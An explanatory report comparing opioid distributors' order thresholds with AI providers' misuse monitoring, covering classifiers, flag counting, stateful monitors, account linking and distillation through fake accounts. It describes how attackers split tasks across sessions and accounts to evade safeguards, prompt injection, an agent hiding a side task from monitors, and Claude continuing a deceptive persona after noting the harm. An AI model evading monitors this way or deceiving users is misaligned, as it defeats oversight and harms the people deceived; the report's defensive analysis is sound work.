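The first limit keeps rising because each month's order goes into the average for the next. If orders grow by a steady 20% a month, each one is about 2.7 times the average of the previous twelve months, so it never reaches three times the average. After a second year of this growth, the owner could be buying almost 400,000 pills a month. The rule catches steady growth only above about 23% a month.

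A stricter rule, like the one in the Masters case software, would have caught the pharmacy earlier. It would have held the first increase, from 5,000 pills to 6,000, because that was a new six-month high. But it would also have held orders from every honest pharmacy that reached a six-month high.

The comparison with similar pharmacies works better in this example, because it flags the seventh month and the owner cannot raise the limit by ordering more. Local population would also be a useful check. In a town of 3,000 people, 44,600 pills a month is about 15 for every resident.

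Both comparisons have weaknesses. Comparing a pharmacy with similar ones depends on how they are grouped. H.D. Smith grouped pharmacies by total sales, so one that bought enough might have moved into a group with a higher limit. If several pharmacies in a group are supplying dealers, they also raise the group's average. Pills per resident can mislead when patients travel from elsewhere. According to Cardinal's notes, Family Discount drew customers from a 35-mile radius. A pharmacy next to a cancer hospital will always look suspicious by this measure. These limits are useful for deciding which pharmacies to ask about, but someone still has to check the answers.

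### A redesign that flagged fewer orders

Starting in 2007, AmerisourceBergen (now Cencora) compared each pharmacy with similar customers. The Department of Justice's civil complaint, *United States of America v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation* (2022), alleges that the company later weakened this system on purpose. The company disputes the claims, and the government would have to prove them at trial.

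Under the original system, a pharmacy's limit was typically about three times the average for its size group. The software flagged less than 1% of controlled-drug orders, but still delayed thousands of shipments. In both 2013 and 2014, the company sent the DEA more than 35,000 suspicious order reports.

The company began a redesign in 2014 and introduced it in August 2015. The new software ran three tests:

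- It compared the order with the customer's own history.
- It compared the customer's last 30 days of orders with those of similar customers.
- It compared the same 30 days with a much higher limit, up to ten times the one in the second test.

The software held an order only if the order failed at least two of the tests. If an order was far too large for that customer but the 30-day total stayed within the group's limit, the software released it without review.

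Requiring two signs of trouble reduces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 2% of honest orders, and the mistakes are unrelated, only 0.04% of honest orders will fail both. But this also lets through any customer who fails only one. The slowly growing pharmacy looks normal compared with its own history, so software that requires both signs would not stop it until it reached the highest limit. If that limit is ten times the group's, or 150,000 pills, the alert comes in the nineteenth month instead of the seventh. The design also fits the law badly, because any one of the drug rule's three tests is enough to make an order suspicious.

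The government says the company knew that the new software would flag fewer orders. A consultant had considered a simple test that would flag customers who placed two or three times their usual number of orders in a month, but the company left it out. In 2017 the software flagged about 0.29% of orders. The company reported fewer than 350 orders that year, about 99% fewer than in 2014, while its two main competitors reported about 200,000 and 40,000. According to the complaint, the executive in charge of preventing diversion applauded the fall in flagged orders.

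According to the complaint, staff did not use the time saved by having fewer alerts to examine the remaining ones properly. Until late 2017, warehouse employees with minimal training could clear flagged orders for drugs that the company classed as low or medium risk, including fentanyl. One member of the specialist team reviewed about 43,200 orders in a year, although he spent less than half his working time on reviews. He admitted that he often cleared an order in about 45 seconds.

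The number of suspicious orders a distributor reports is also a poor measure of how suspicious its customers are. According to a Becker's ASC summary of a report that Senator Claire McCaskill released in July 2018, McKesson and AmerisourceBergen each shipped about 650 million opioid doses into Missouri from 2012 through 2017. McKesson reported more than 16,000 suspicious orders and AmerisourceBergen fewer than 250, a more than 60-fold difference that is unlikely to reflect how suspicious their customers were.

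AmerisourceBergen said it investigated every flagged order in detail instead of reporting them all. This doesn't justify its low count if many of the investigations lasted 45 seconds. McKesson's high count doesn't show that it chose its limits well. For years it had told the DEA only about customers it stopped supplying, and it did not report any suspicious orders from a West Virginia pharmacy until 2013.

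In November 2023, a federal judge let most of the case against AmerisourceBergen go ahead. He also ruled that the government could seek penalties only for failures after October 2018, when Congress wrote the reporting duty into the statute (Insurance Journal, 2023). The redesign predates October 2018, but the company told the House committee in March 2018 that the system was still in use. The Department of Justice put the maximum penalty at $109,374 for each suspicious opioid order that the company failed to report after October 2018.

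The case has apparently not reached trial or a settlement. Shareholders separately sued the company's executives and directors over its opioid distribution, and Montgomery (2025), in *$111.25M Del. Settlement Proposed For Cencora Opioid Suits*, reported a tentative settlement.

### The distributors' defence

When local governments in West Virginia sued the three largest distributors, the companies blamed a rise in prescriptions, the pill quotas set by federal officials, and poor communication, according to Insurance Journal. Each argument has some merit.

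Doctors with valid licences wrote many of the prescriptions behind these orders. But a general rise in prescribing should increase orders everywhere. DEA figures showed some West Virginia pharmacies receiving up to six times as much hydrocodone as the state's average rural pharmacy. Comparing similar pharmacies removes most of the general rise, and the distributor then has to explain the remaining difference.

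Cencora's *Executive perspective* accuses the DEA of failing to use its quotas against opioid abuse. This argument is weaker, because a national quota does not determine how many tablets should go to Kermit. The House committee also criticised the agency's enforcement, though.

The distributors have a better case when they complain about the DEA's guidance. In 1998 a DEA task force proposed a formula for finding excessive orders, and Cardinal used a DEA algorithm to produce monthly reports. In December 2007 the agency told distributors that monthly reports on orders they had already filled did not satisfy the rule. It also said that it would not endorse any system and that they should stop relying on any approval they thought they had received. It has since called "arbitrary thresholds" inappropriate and harmful to legitimate patients, but it still sets none. According to Law360's *United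 States of America v. AmerisourceBergen Corporation et al*, AmerisourceBergen complained in court that the DEA had "unfairly set a trap". The judge ruled out penalties for the years before October 2018, which gave the company part of what it wanted.

Still, vague rules do not excuse a company for ignoring its own limits. McKesson told the DEA that 8,000 doses a month was "a conservative yet realistic threshold" and then sent one pharmacy more than that every day. The DEA's guidance was also sometimes specific. Starting in 2005, its officials met four of the five distributors individually and showed each one examples of its own customers whose orders suggested diversion.

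Joe Rannazzisi, who ran the DEA's diversion office from 2006 to 2015, testified in the West Virginia case that the distributors' monitoring had suffered a "systematic failure". McKesson's lawyer replied that he had not reviewed the monitoring systems himself. Rannazzisi also said that he knew of no investigation showing that the companies had shipped orders they believed were suspicious. This gives the distributors only limited support, because a company with very high order limits seldom looks at an order closely enough to judge whether it is suspicious.

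Cencora points out that the federal judge in that case found in 2022 that the distributors had complied with the law, a ruling the local governments appealed. The House committee cautions that its case studies, which come from one of the areas where the epidemic was worst, do not necessarily represent how the distributors behaved elsewhere. The case studies are good evidence of how thresholds can fail, but not of how often they fail.

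### Choosing limits for API customers

A model provider should first decide what to count. Rannazzisi testified that McKesson's system had missed generic drugs containing hydrocodone, which would have made its totals far too low. A provider would make a similar mistake if it set a separate limit for each model, because a customer could stay under every limit by switching between models. It would do better to keep one total for each risky type of use, such as requests to write code that breaks into computers, much as distributors count drug families.

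The provider should then compare that total with the account's own history, with similar customers, and with what the customer said it would do. AmerisourceBergen asked new pharmacies how much they expected to buy but, according to the complaint, regularly let them order far more. If a company said it was building a homework tool for one school and now sends a million requests a day, the provider should ask what has changed.

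Pharmacies, however, are a poor guide to how fast an AI provider's customers normally grow. A new app can become popular in a weekend and see its traffic rise twentyfold, so a provider that blocked every sudden rise would mostly block successful customers. When ordinary use crosses a limit, the provider should look more closely or ask the customer about it. Automatic blocking makes more sense for the few capabilities that could do serious harm and that hardly any honest customer needs in bulk.

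Providers also limit how fast each customer can send requests, to avoid overloading their servers. They should keep these limits separate from the thresholds for misuse. A customer that pays more may reasonably get more capacity, but automatically raising its misuse threshold at the same time would repeat what McKesson's staff allegedly did in Aurora.

For each increase in a misuse threshold, the provider should record a reason, some evidence that the reason is true, and an expiry date. If increases had expired after six months, Cardinal would have had to justify Hurley's 155,000 doses again by the end of 2008. The provider should also regularly list the thresholds that are far above actual use and those that staff raised just before a customer reached them.

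Before changing its rules, a provider can test the new ones on the past traffic of accounts it has already caught, and on invented accounts that grow slowly like the pharmacy above. This shows which abusers the new rules would miss, and not just how much work they would save by producing fewer alerts. The provider will not have caught every abuser, so it should also review a random sample of accounts that stayed below the threshold. If misuse is about as common in that sample as among accounts above the threshold, the threshold is set at the wrong level or is based on the wrong measure.

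## Watching how one API account is used

A provider has to recognise risky requests before it can limit them. Nobody can read millions of exchanges a day, so software scores each one for risk as it happens. The provider can then count the high scores, summarise what an account is doing, follow a task over many requests, and compare customers. These steps can catch misuse that no single exchange reveals, but most require the provider to keep what the customer wrote.

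### Scoring one exchange

A misuse classifier is a program that takes a request, usually with the model's reply, and scores how likely the exchange is to be harmful. The provider blocks the reply if the score is above a certain threshold, and may only record a flag if the score passes just a lower one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) lists such classifiers among the methods Google DeepMind could use, along with monitoring the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working out an answer) and having people audit its output.

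The provider has to run the classifier on harmless requests too, so a good one must use little compute. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) compares several designs. One that scored full exchanges added 150% to the compute used, while the final version adds 3.5%. In the final version, a light check can clear most traffic before a more compute-intensive one examines the rest.

In December 2025, the final version scored real requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without affecting the replies. It would have refused 0.05% of them. This figure includes correct refusals as well as mistakes, so the false positive rate was at most about one in 2,000 honest requests.

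The refusal rate doesn't measure how much misuse got through. Testers looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method for getting the model to answer many kinds of forbidden questions. They found none that got answers to all eight target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

Broader safeguards trigger more often. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, Anthropic says that Fable 5 hands blocked cyber, biology and chemistry queries to an older model in under 5% of sessions. A session can contain many requests, so this figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%. But if the true share is near 5%, most of the people affected must be honest, so one block is weak evidence against a customer.

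A classifier can also miss a fraud even when it labels each exchange reasonably. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio based in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, Claude played more than 4,700 personas, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 people. Users bought in-app coins to keep the conversations going. The studio also hired real people, about one for every three personas, to make video calls and follow users on social media so that the apps seemed genuine.

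The deception was not visible in any single exchange. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary companion app, whose users know they are talking to software. The studio told the model never to admit to being automated, but an honest role-play app may also want its characters to stay in character. The fraud was in the advertising and the payments, which the model never handled. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but still replied in character.

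A provider could find this kind of fraud by checking what the customer tells its own users, perhaps by downloading the app and reading its store page. That takes a person perhaps half an hour, so the provider needs a reason to pick this customer. The studio also spread its traffic over many accounts and resellers, so no single account would have shown the full scale.

### Research with two possible purposes

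In biology, even someone who knows the whole context may be unable to tell what a piece of research is for. Anthropic's report includes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could be used for medicine or weapons.

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The project would have altered the chikungunya virus, which causes fever and severe pain, to study how it spreads and evades the immune system. Similar research can lead to better vaccines. Anthropic investigated because the applicants appeared to be civilians but the work was to take place at a military institute. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reported that Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said the company did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon.

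Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's stronger models block such work, so the project went ahead using only two of the company's weakest models, which received thousands of messages. Anthropic estimates that these models gave limited help, mostly with data analysis and study design.

In the third case, a user worked with a much stronger model and drafted a complete grant application in about an hour. The application was about how poxviruses evade the immune system, and it proposed weakening a virus by deleting one of its genes. The classifiers let it through, though someone else could use the same finding to learn which gene to preserve.

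The other two researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One compiled an atlas of venom molecules to design painkillers, but the atlas could also help to design paralysing agents. The other redesigned toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The classifier let most of this work proceed, as Anthropic intended, because it is designed to keep novices away from known weapons and these molecules were new.

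Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm. It concluded that a classifier cannot reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical work like this, and that the only safe way to offer the strongest biological capabilities is through trusted access programmes. The cases support the first conclusion well, but outsiders can't check them because Anthropic chose the five and did not name the institutions, the countries or most of the agents.

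Anthropic banned the venom and toxin researchers for using Claude from a region where it does not offer service. A scientist doing the same work in a supported country would not have broken that rule, and the provider would have had to judge the biology itself. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A provider that treated the institution's name as proof of misuse would have been wrong most of the time.

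### Counting flags

A single flag is weak evidence of misuse, but a provider can add up an account's flags over a week or a month. To do this, it needs only the record of flags, not the text that triggered them. Shah and colleagues suggest restricting users who often trigger the monitors.

Suppose a classifier flags 0.1% of ordinary requests. A customer that sends 20,000 requests a week should get about 20 flags. If each flag is an independent accident, the weekly count has a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of about 4.5, the square root of 20. A week with 25 flags is normal. A week with 60 would happen by chance less than once in a trillion weeks, so this customer is almost certainly doing something that ordinary customers don't do.

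The flags may still have an innocent cause. Flags tend to come in clusters, because an employee may ask twenty questions about one alarming document, or a faulty program may send the same request repeatedly. The provider should first remove duplicates and count separate conversations instead of requests. Otherwise, the one-in-a-trillion figure will make an ordinary software bug look like deliberate misuse.

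Counting flags works badly for small accounts. An innocent customer who sends 500 requests a week should average half a flag, but will reach three by chance in about 1.4% of weeks. If the provider has 10,000 such customers, about 140 of them will reach three each week. A criminal who needs only a few dozen answers can get them before the account has enough flags to distinguish it from innocent ones.

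The method is better suited to stolen accounts. In one of Anthropic's cases, criminals suspected of links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, took a company's API key, the secret code that identifies it to the provider. They used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks don't help here because the account's owner is real and honest. But a sudden run of dozens of flags stands out against a company's long record of harmless requests.

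### Telling end users apart

The 60 flags might all come from one person. A marketing-email company, for example, can label each request with a code that stands for the subscriber, called an end-user identifier. The provider can then count flags per subscriber.

If the company has 900 subscribers and the 60 flags come from 55 of them, the classifier is probably misjudging some common kind of marketing text. If 45 of the flags come from one subscriber, the provider can send that subscriber's code to the company and ask it to investigate, while the other 899 keep their service.

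The company can hide subscribers' identities from the provider by using a random number as each subscriber's code and keeping the list of names to itself. This is safer than scrambling email addresses with a standard formula, because anyone with a list of addresses can apply the same formula and look for matches. Each subscriber's number has to stay the same for months so that the provider can add up their activity over time.

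User identifiers depend on the API customer's honesty. A company that wants to protect an abuser can keep changing the identifiers or use the same one for everybody. The provider can catch the crudest tricks by comparing the identifiers with what the company said about its business. For example, a tool with 900 subscribers should not produce 40,000 different identifiers a week. Even when the company is honest, a subscriber it has banned can sign up again under another name.

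Unauthorised resellers have the least reason to give the provider accurate identifiers for their customers. The poxvirus application came through an account that looked like one user but relayed tens of thousands of messages between Claude and more than a dozen unrelated customers in a few days. Accurate identifiers would have let a reviewer separate the virologist's work from everyone else's.

### Summarising an account

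A reviewer who opens a flagged account may find thousands of messages. A language model can briefly summarize what the customer seems to be doing, combining facts from different conversations.

Anthropic describes a Russian procurement manager who asked for price quotations, tender documents and lists of suppliers, requests that looked ordinary one at a time. The same account also held briefings to his director on how to route goods through a third country to get around European trade controls. A summary covering both would have shown what the price quotations were for.

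A summary can also leave out the one sentence that matters, or repeat the customer's cover story as fact. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, test an alternative in which one model picks out quotations from the record and another scores them. They cite Arike and colleagues, who found that monitors often do better with less to read. A reviewer can also check quotations against the original.

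Anthropic's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It includes only banned accounts with enough detail to analyse. For each account, the team wrote a summary, extracted the attack techniques and matched them to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. This produced 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

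The team also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, based on the attacker's threat profile, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential damage. It added these three parts instead of multiplying them, so that a case with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score.

Most of the attackers used Claude for preparation. Of the 832 attackers, 560 used it to develop malware, while only 54 used it for lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network). Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group, and lateral movement predicted a high score better than any other technique. The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this increase.

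Some of the obvious warning signs were only weakly correlated with the risk score. The number of techniques an attacker used had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Technical skill had a correlation of 0.28 with the rest of the score. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

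A state-sponsored espionage group got the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts used. It stood out for the software it had built around Claude, which carried out successive stages of an attack with little human help. A monitor that only counted kinds of suspicious requests would have ranked the group with dozens of medium-risk accounts.

The study can help a provider rank the attackers it has already caught by risk, but not find new ones. Its sample contains no honest customers, so it cannot show how many professional security testers would have been matched to the same techniques. The link between lateral movement and risk may also be partly circular, because the risk score includes potential damage, and an attacker already inside a network can do more damage. Guru and colleagues give no error rate for the summaries.

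### Following a task split into parts

Customers who expect a refusal can break a harmful task into harmless-looking pieces. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes people who used a model to get remote jobs under false identities. They asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as any job seeker might. A monitor can detect this only if it keeps a record of earlier requests, which researchers call state.

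Splitting a task across sessions gets past current safeguards at least some of the time. Anthropic found that Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of malware and fake login pages, but that its safeguards were less consistent when he spread the work over later, smaller sessions.

Pramod and colleagues built a test set of about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents, which are models that work through tasks using tools such as email. The agent causes harm in some transcripts and not in others. They tested 17 monitor set-ups, each of which gave a suspicion score as the agent worked, based on some or all of the transcript so far. The set-ups that judged the agent's actions did well on split tasks, with an AUC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful transcript would get a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 95% of the time.

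They did much worse at raising the alarm at the right moment. In one transcript, the agent drafts an email to trick people into revealing their passwords at message 14, decides to send it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 1 would be a guess, and one at message 71 would be too late. On split tasks, all 17 set-ups were poor at raising the first alarm after the agent first committed to harm but before it completed the attack. A provider could use them to decide whom to ban, but should not rely on them to prevent the damage.

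When Pramod and colleagues measured how many attacks a monitor caught, they also allowed a high rate of false alerts, letting it flag up to 10% of harmless transcripts. At that rate, a service that handles a million conversations a day would get up to 100,000 false alerts. A model wrote most of the test conversations, so real customers may be harder to judge.

The same test set includes cases where the customer is the victim. An agent may read an email that contains hidden instructions and carry them out, an attack called prompt injection. Monitors based on the agent's actions detected this with an AUC of 0.99, while those based on the content of the conversation had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance. The provider has to find out who gave the harmful instruction before it blames the customer.

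Giving a monitor a longer history isn't enough. Pramod and colleagues cite an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an agent hid a side task across several code changes. Monitors that simply received more of the history missed the side task, and only one that kept track of growing suspicion caught it.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, tested what happens when an attacker also spreads the pieces over separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught nearly every attack that stayed within one conversation, with 0.05 false positives per session, but only about 20% of those that were spread out.

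The paper's own monitor starts with the ordinary suspicion score. It then converts each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, groups similar conversations, and adds up the scores within each group. If the total is high enough, a language model examines the related conversations together. In simulated traffic, this caught the spread-out attacks about 30% earlier, with almost no delay for about 99% of requests.

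The advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, and a large provider probably has far more. Grouping conversations within one account should be easier, because there is much less harmless traffic to search.

### Comparing similar customers

A provider should compare a customer's flags with those of similar businesses. The customer with 60 flags has more than an ordinary customer, who would have about 20. But suppose security firms normally have 0.4% of their requests flagged because they analyse malicious software all day. A typical security firm sending 20,000 requests would then have 80 flags, so 60 would be no reason for concern if the customer is a security firm. If the customer runs a recipe app, the provider should review the account immediately.

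To make this comparison, a provider needs each account's flag rate and a list of which customers belong together, which is harder to produce. The drug distributor H.D. Smith grouped pharmacies by sales, but an API customer's size is a poor guide to how many flags it should have. Grouping customers by what they do makes more sense.

A provider can group customers by the purpose they gave at sign-up, but then an attacker who claims to run a security firm gets four times the allowance. Grouping customers by their actual traffic may not help, because an attacker's requests resemble a security firm's and would land in the same group. The provider therefore has to verify the purpose before it applies the more lenient standard, for example by asking the firm for proof that its clients agreed to the tests.

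Some customers have too few peers for a useful average, especially if they are building something new. Others look too much like legitimate customers to stand out. The dating-app studio generated about 170,000 messages a day across its accounts, which would not look strange for a popular companion app. Anthropic and OpenAI give no error rates for peer comparison in the works discussed here, so a provider would have to measure its own.

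### What zero data retention takes away

Under zero data retention, a provider can still count flags if it records them without the text. But it has no text to summarise, it cannot follow a task from one day to the next, and a reviewer cannot check whether a flag was correct.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that under zero retention, the company's existing safety systems evaluate each interaction individually, although some serious risks become visible only across several. OpenAI still offers zero retention for its most capable models. It does keep images that may show child sexual abuse for manual review, because the law requires it to report such material.

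Anthropic took the opposite course in June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps requests and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days, and longer if its systems flag them. Staff cannot read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged content, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an Anthropic risk report in which the company said it expected the rule to be unpopular with customers and called it essential for detecting attacks that span multiple requests.

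Anthropic's biology cases support its argument. The platform behind the chikungunya application served dozens of researchers in countries where Anthropic does not operate, and it used a zero-retention service to hide what they wrote. After Anthropic banned the accounts it had found, the platform's users continued to access Claude through zero-retention partners.

However, the 30-day rule would not have covered this platform's use of older models. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, as of November 2026 the rule applies only to the Fable and Mythos models, and eligible customers can keep zero retention on all others. Every misuse case in the September report except one distillation case involved those other models. Some eligible customers can also temporarily use Fable without retention for internal business applications.

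Cloud platforms further divide the record of a customer's use. Amazon keeps the content retained on its Bedrock platform, and AWS's *Data retention* says that sharing it with model providers is not currently supported. If a customer buys Claude both from Anthropic and through Bedrock, neither company can read the customer's whole history.

Both model providers are now trying to analyse stored conversations without reading them. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any flags to the customer. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the system entered public beta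 in November 2026 and that its alerts contain no prompts or responses.

This arrangement suits a bank that wants to know whether an employee is misusing Claude or a thief has its API key. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* noted that the bank also has to find people to review the alerts. The arrangement is much less useful if the customer itself is the criminal. The dating-app studio, for example, would have received the warnings about its own fraud.

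OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, deals with this better. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can act on them, but its staff never see the conversation. OpenAI was testing the system with early customers in August 2026 and planned to begin a wider rollout in September.

An honest customer that receives a mistaken alert may have to choose between accepting the penalty and showing OpenAI the confidential text it wanted to protect. How often this happens depends on the system's false positive rate, which OpenAI did not give in its announcement.

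## Linking accounts and seeing past resellers

The customer with 20,000 requests and 60 flags a week can make its excess flags harder to notice by opening nine more accounts and splitting its traffic equally among the ten. Each account then sends 2,000 requests and gets 6 flags, while an ordinary account of that size would get about 2. An innocent account gets 6 or more by chance in about 1.7% of weeks, so a provider with 10,000 such accounts would see about 166 of them reach that level every week. But the ten accounts together still have 60 flags against an expected 20, which is far too many to be chance.

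This sum is evidence only if the provider grouped the accounts for some reason other than their flags. Any ten of the 166 unlucky accounts also have at least 60 flags between them, so a provider that grouped the accounts with the most flags would wrongly identify a criminal network every week. The provider needs separate evidence, such as a shared payment card, that one person or organisation controls all ten.

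### Split deposits and split orders

US banks must report cash transactions that add up to more than $10,000 for one customer in one day. Someone with $45,000 in cash might try to avoid a report by depositing $9,000 at each of five branches. This is called structuring, and it is a crime even if the money was earned legally. A bank that knows the five deposits belong to the same person has to add them up. If the customer uses five different banks, each sees only its own $9,000 deposit and can't tell that the total is over $10,000.

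The depositor knows to stop at $9,000 because the limit is public. The *Final Distributor Settlement Agreement* (2022), which settled opioid claims against AmerisourceBergen, Cardinal Health and McKesson, bars the companies from telling pharmacies how they calculate thresholds or warning them that they are getting close. A model provider can likewise keep its misuse thresholds secret while still publishing the ordinary limits on how fast a customer may send requests.

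Keeping order limits secret doesn't help much when a pharmacy has several suppliers. If three distributors each set a limit of 15,000 pills a month, a pharmacy can buy 14,000 from each. It gets 42,000 pills a month, and each distributor sees a customer within its limit.

The settlement requires a data clearinghouse run by an outside vendor. The three distributors must send it a record of every sale, with the drug, date, quantity and customer. These records include drugs that are not controlled, which helps show how large a pharmacy is. The distributors must also report, within five business days, any pharmacy they have cut off or turned away over diversion concerns.

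A distributor that looks up a pharmacy would see the total from all participating suppliers, but not how much each rival sold. The Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse Request for Proposal* (2022) calls this "blinded data". Each distributor in the example would see 42,000 pills instead of 14,000.

In the last planned phase, the clearinghouse would compare orders with a common threshold before anything shipped, and divide each pharmacy's permitted amount among its suppliers. Any distributor may opt out of that phase. Until that phase begins, the settlement only requires distributors to "consider" the combined totals when they set their own limits.

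The project is late. The 2022 tender set November 2023 as the start of the first phase and November 2025 as a tentative date for the last. Cencora's *Helping combat the opioid epidemic*, which gives figures up to September 2024, reports that during its 2025 financial year the company was still working with a vendor to set up the clearinghouse. An undated page from McKesson still describes the clearinghouse in the future tense, and neither company mentions a pharmacy caught this way. The DEA already runs its own lookup tool, but GAO found in 2020 that the agency had not dealt with known limitations in the data it shares.

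These delays arose among three companies with a binding agreement, and every pharmacy they supply has a DEA registration number that makes its records easy to match. AI customers have no such number, and one company may appear under three names and five email addresses even within a single provider's records. The provider therefore has to start by linking its own accounts.

### Copying a model through thousands of accounts

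The clearest examples of split traffic come from illicit distillation. Distillation itself is legitimate, and AI companies routinely distill their own models. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it says Chinese labs get around this by buying access from proxy services, which run large pools of accounts opened with false identities, stolen cards or stolen keys.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three labs of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account.

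*Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April. In a September report, Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba. The campaign may have grown, or Anthropic may have later linked more of the traffic to the company. The September report also covers Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime.

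Anthropic's figures make it possible to work out how busy an average account was in four of these operations.

| Operation | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's relay | 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | about 6 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | about 13 |
| Zhipu's processing of copied reasoning | 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | about 280 |
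| Alibaba at its peak | 1 day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | about 860 |

A programmer with an AI coding tool can easily send several hundred requests in a day. A daily limit low enough to catch the average Moonshot account would also stop almost all of the provider's customers.

The Moonshot relay was unusual because much of its traffic came from real users. According to Anthropic, people who sent a question to Moonshot's Kimi model sometimes got an answer from Claude without being told. One of them was an engineer whose work for a large Chinese state-owned company included internal code and working passwords. Moonshot allegedly saved at least some of the exchanges and used them for training. A monitor looking for repetitive, machine-written prompts would have trouble detecting such traffic, because thousands of different people wrote the questions.

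Anthropic says DeepSeek did the same with selected users of coding tools. Xiaomi instead replayed its own customers' saved sessions through Claude to produce training data.

### The replies and the evidence

According to the Taiwanese news report *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (林, 2026), Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg on the September claims, and DeepSeek did not answer a query sent outside office hours. China's commerce ministry had already dismissed similar accusations from US security agencies as groundless.

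*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, quotes Tian Feng, who once ran a research institute at SenseTime. He saw Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to hold back a rival. Alibaba had not replied to the newspaper when it published the article. Less than three months later, Anthropic also accused SenseTime.

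Anthropic attributed the February campaigns by matching network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases with help from partners who had seen the same behaviour on their own platforms. It used metadata to trace the DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and metadata from the Moonshot campaign matched the public profiles of senior staff. The timing of the MiniMax campaign fitted MiniMax's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of the MiniMax traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

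The move to a new model is good evidence that somebody was coordinating the accounts, but not of who, since any heavy user might want the latest version. The match with named staff is much stronger evidence of who was responsible, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic has not published the metadata. Anthropic also competes with these labs and wants tighter export controls on China, so it has an interest in the conclusion.

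*Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes commenters who enjoyed the irony of Anthropic's complaint, since the company had paid $1.5 billion to settle with authors whose books it allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. The complaint may be hypocritical, but that has no bearing on whether the accounts were fake.

A more serious objection came in July 2026, after the Trump administration accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with Anthropic's technology. Researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*), and China insisted that its AI industry had made its progress independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). A provider's logs can show that a company collected answers from the provider's model,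 but they are much weaker evidence of how far those answers improved the company's own model. To enforce its terms of service, the provider only needs to show that the company collected the answers.

### Signals that connect accounts

A shared payment method is the most direct link, because strangers rarely use the same card. Providers can also compare network data, which includes the address a request comes from, the company that hosts that address and details of the software that sent it. Timing can connect accounts too, for instance when forty start and stop in the same minute, or when one takes over whenever another reaches its limit. The DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and had identical, synchronised traffic, which Anthropic interpreted as an effort to spread the load, work faster and avoid detection.

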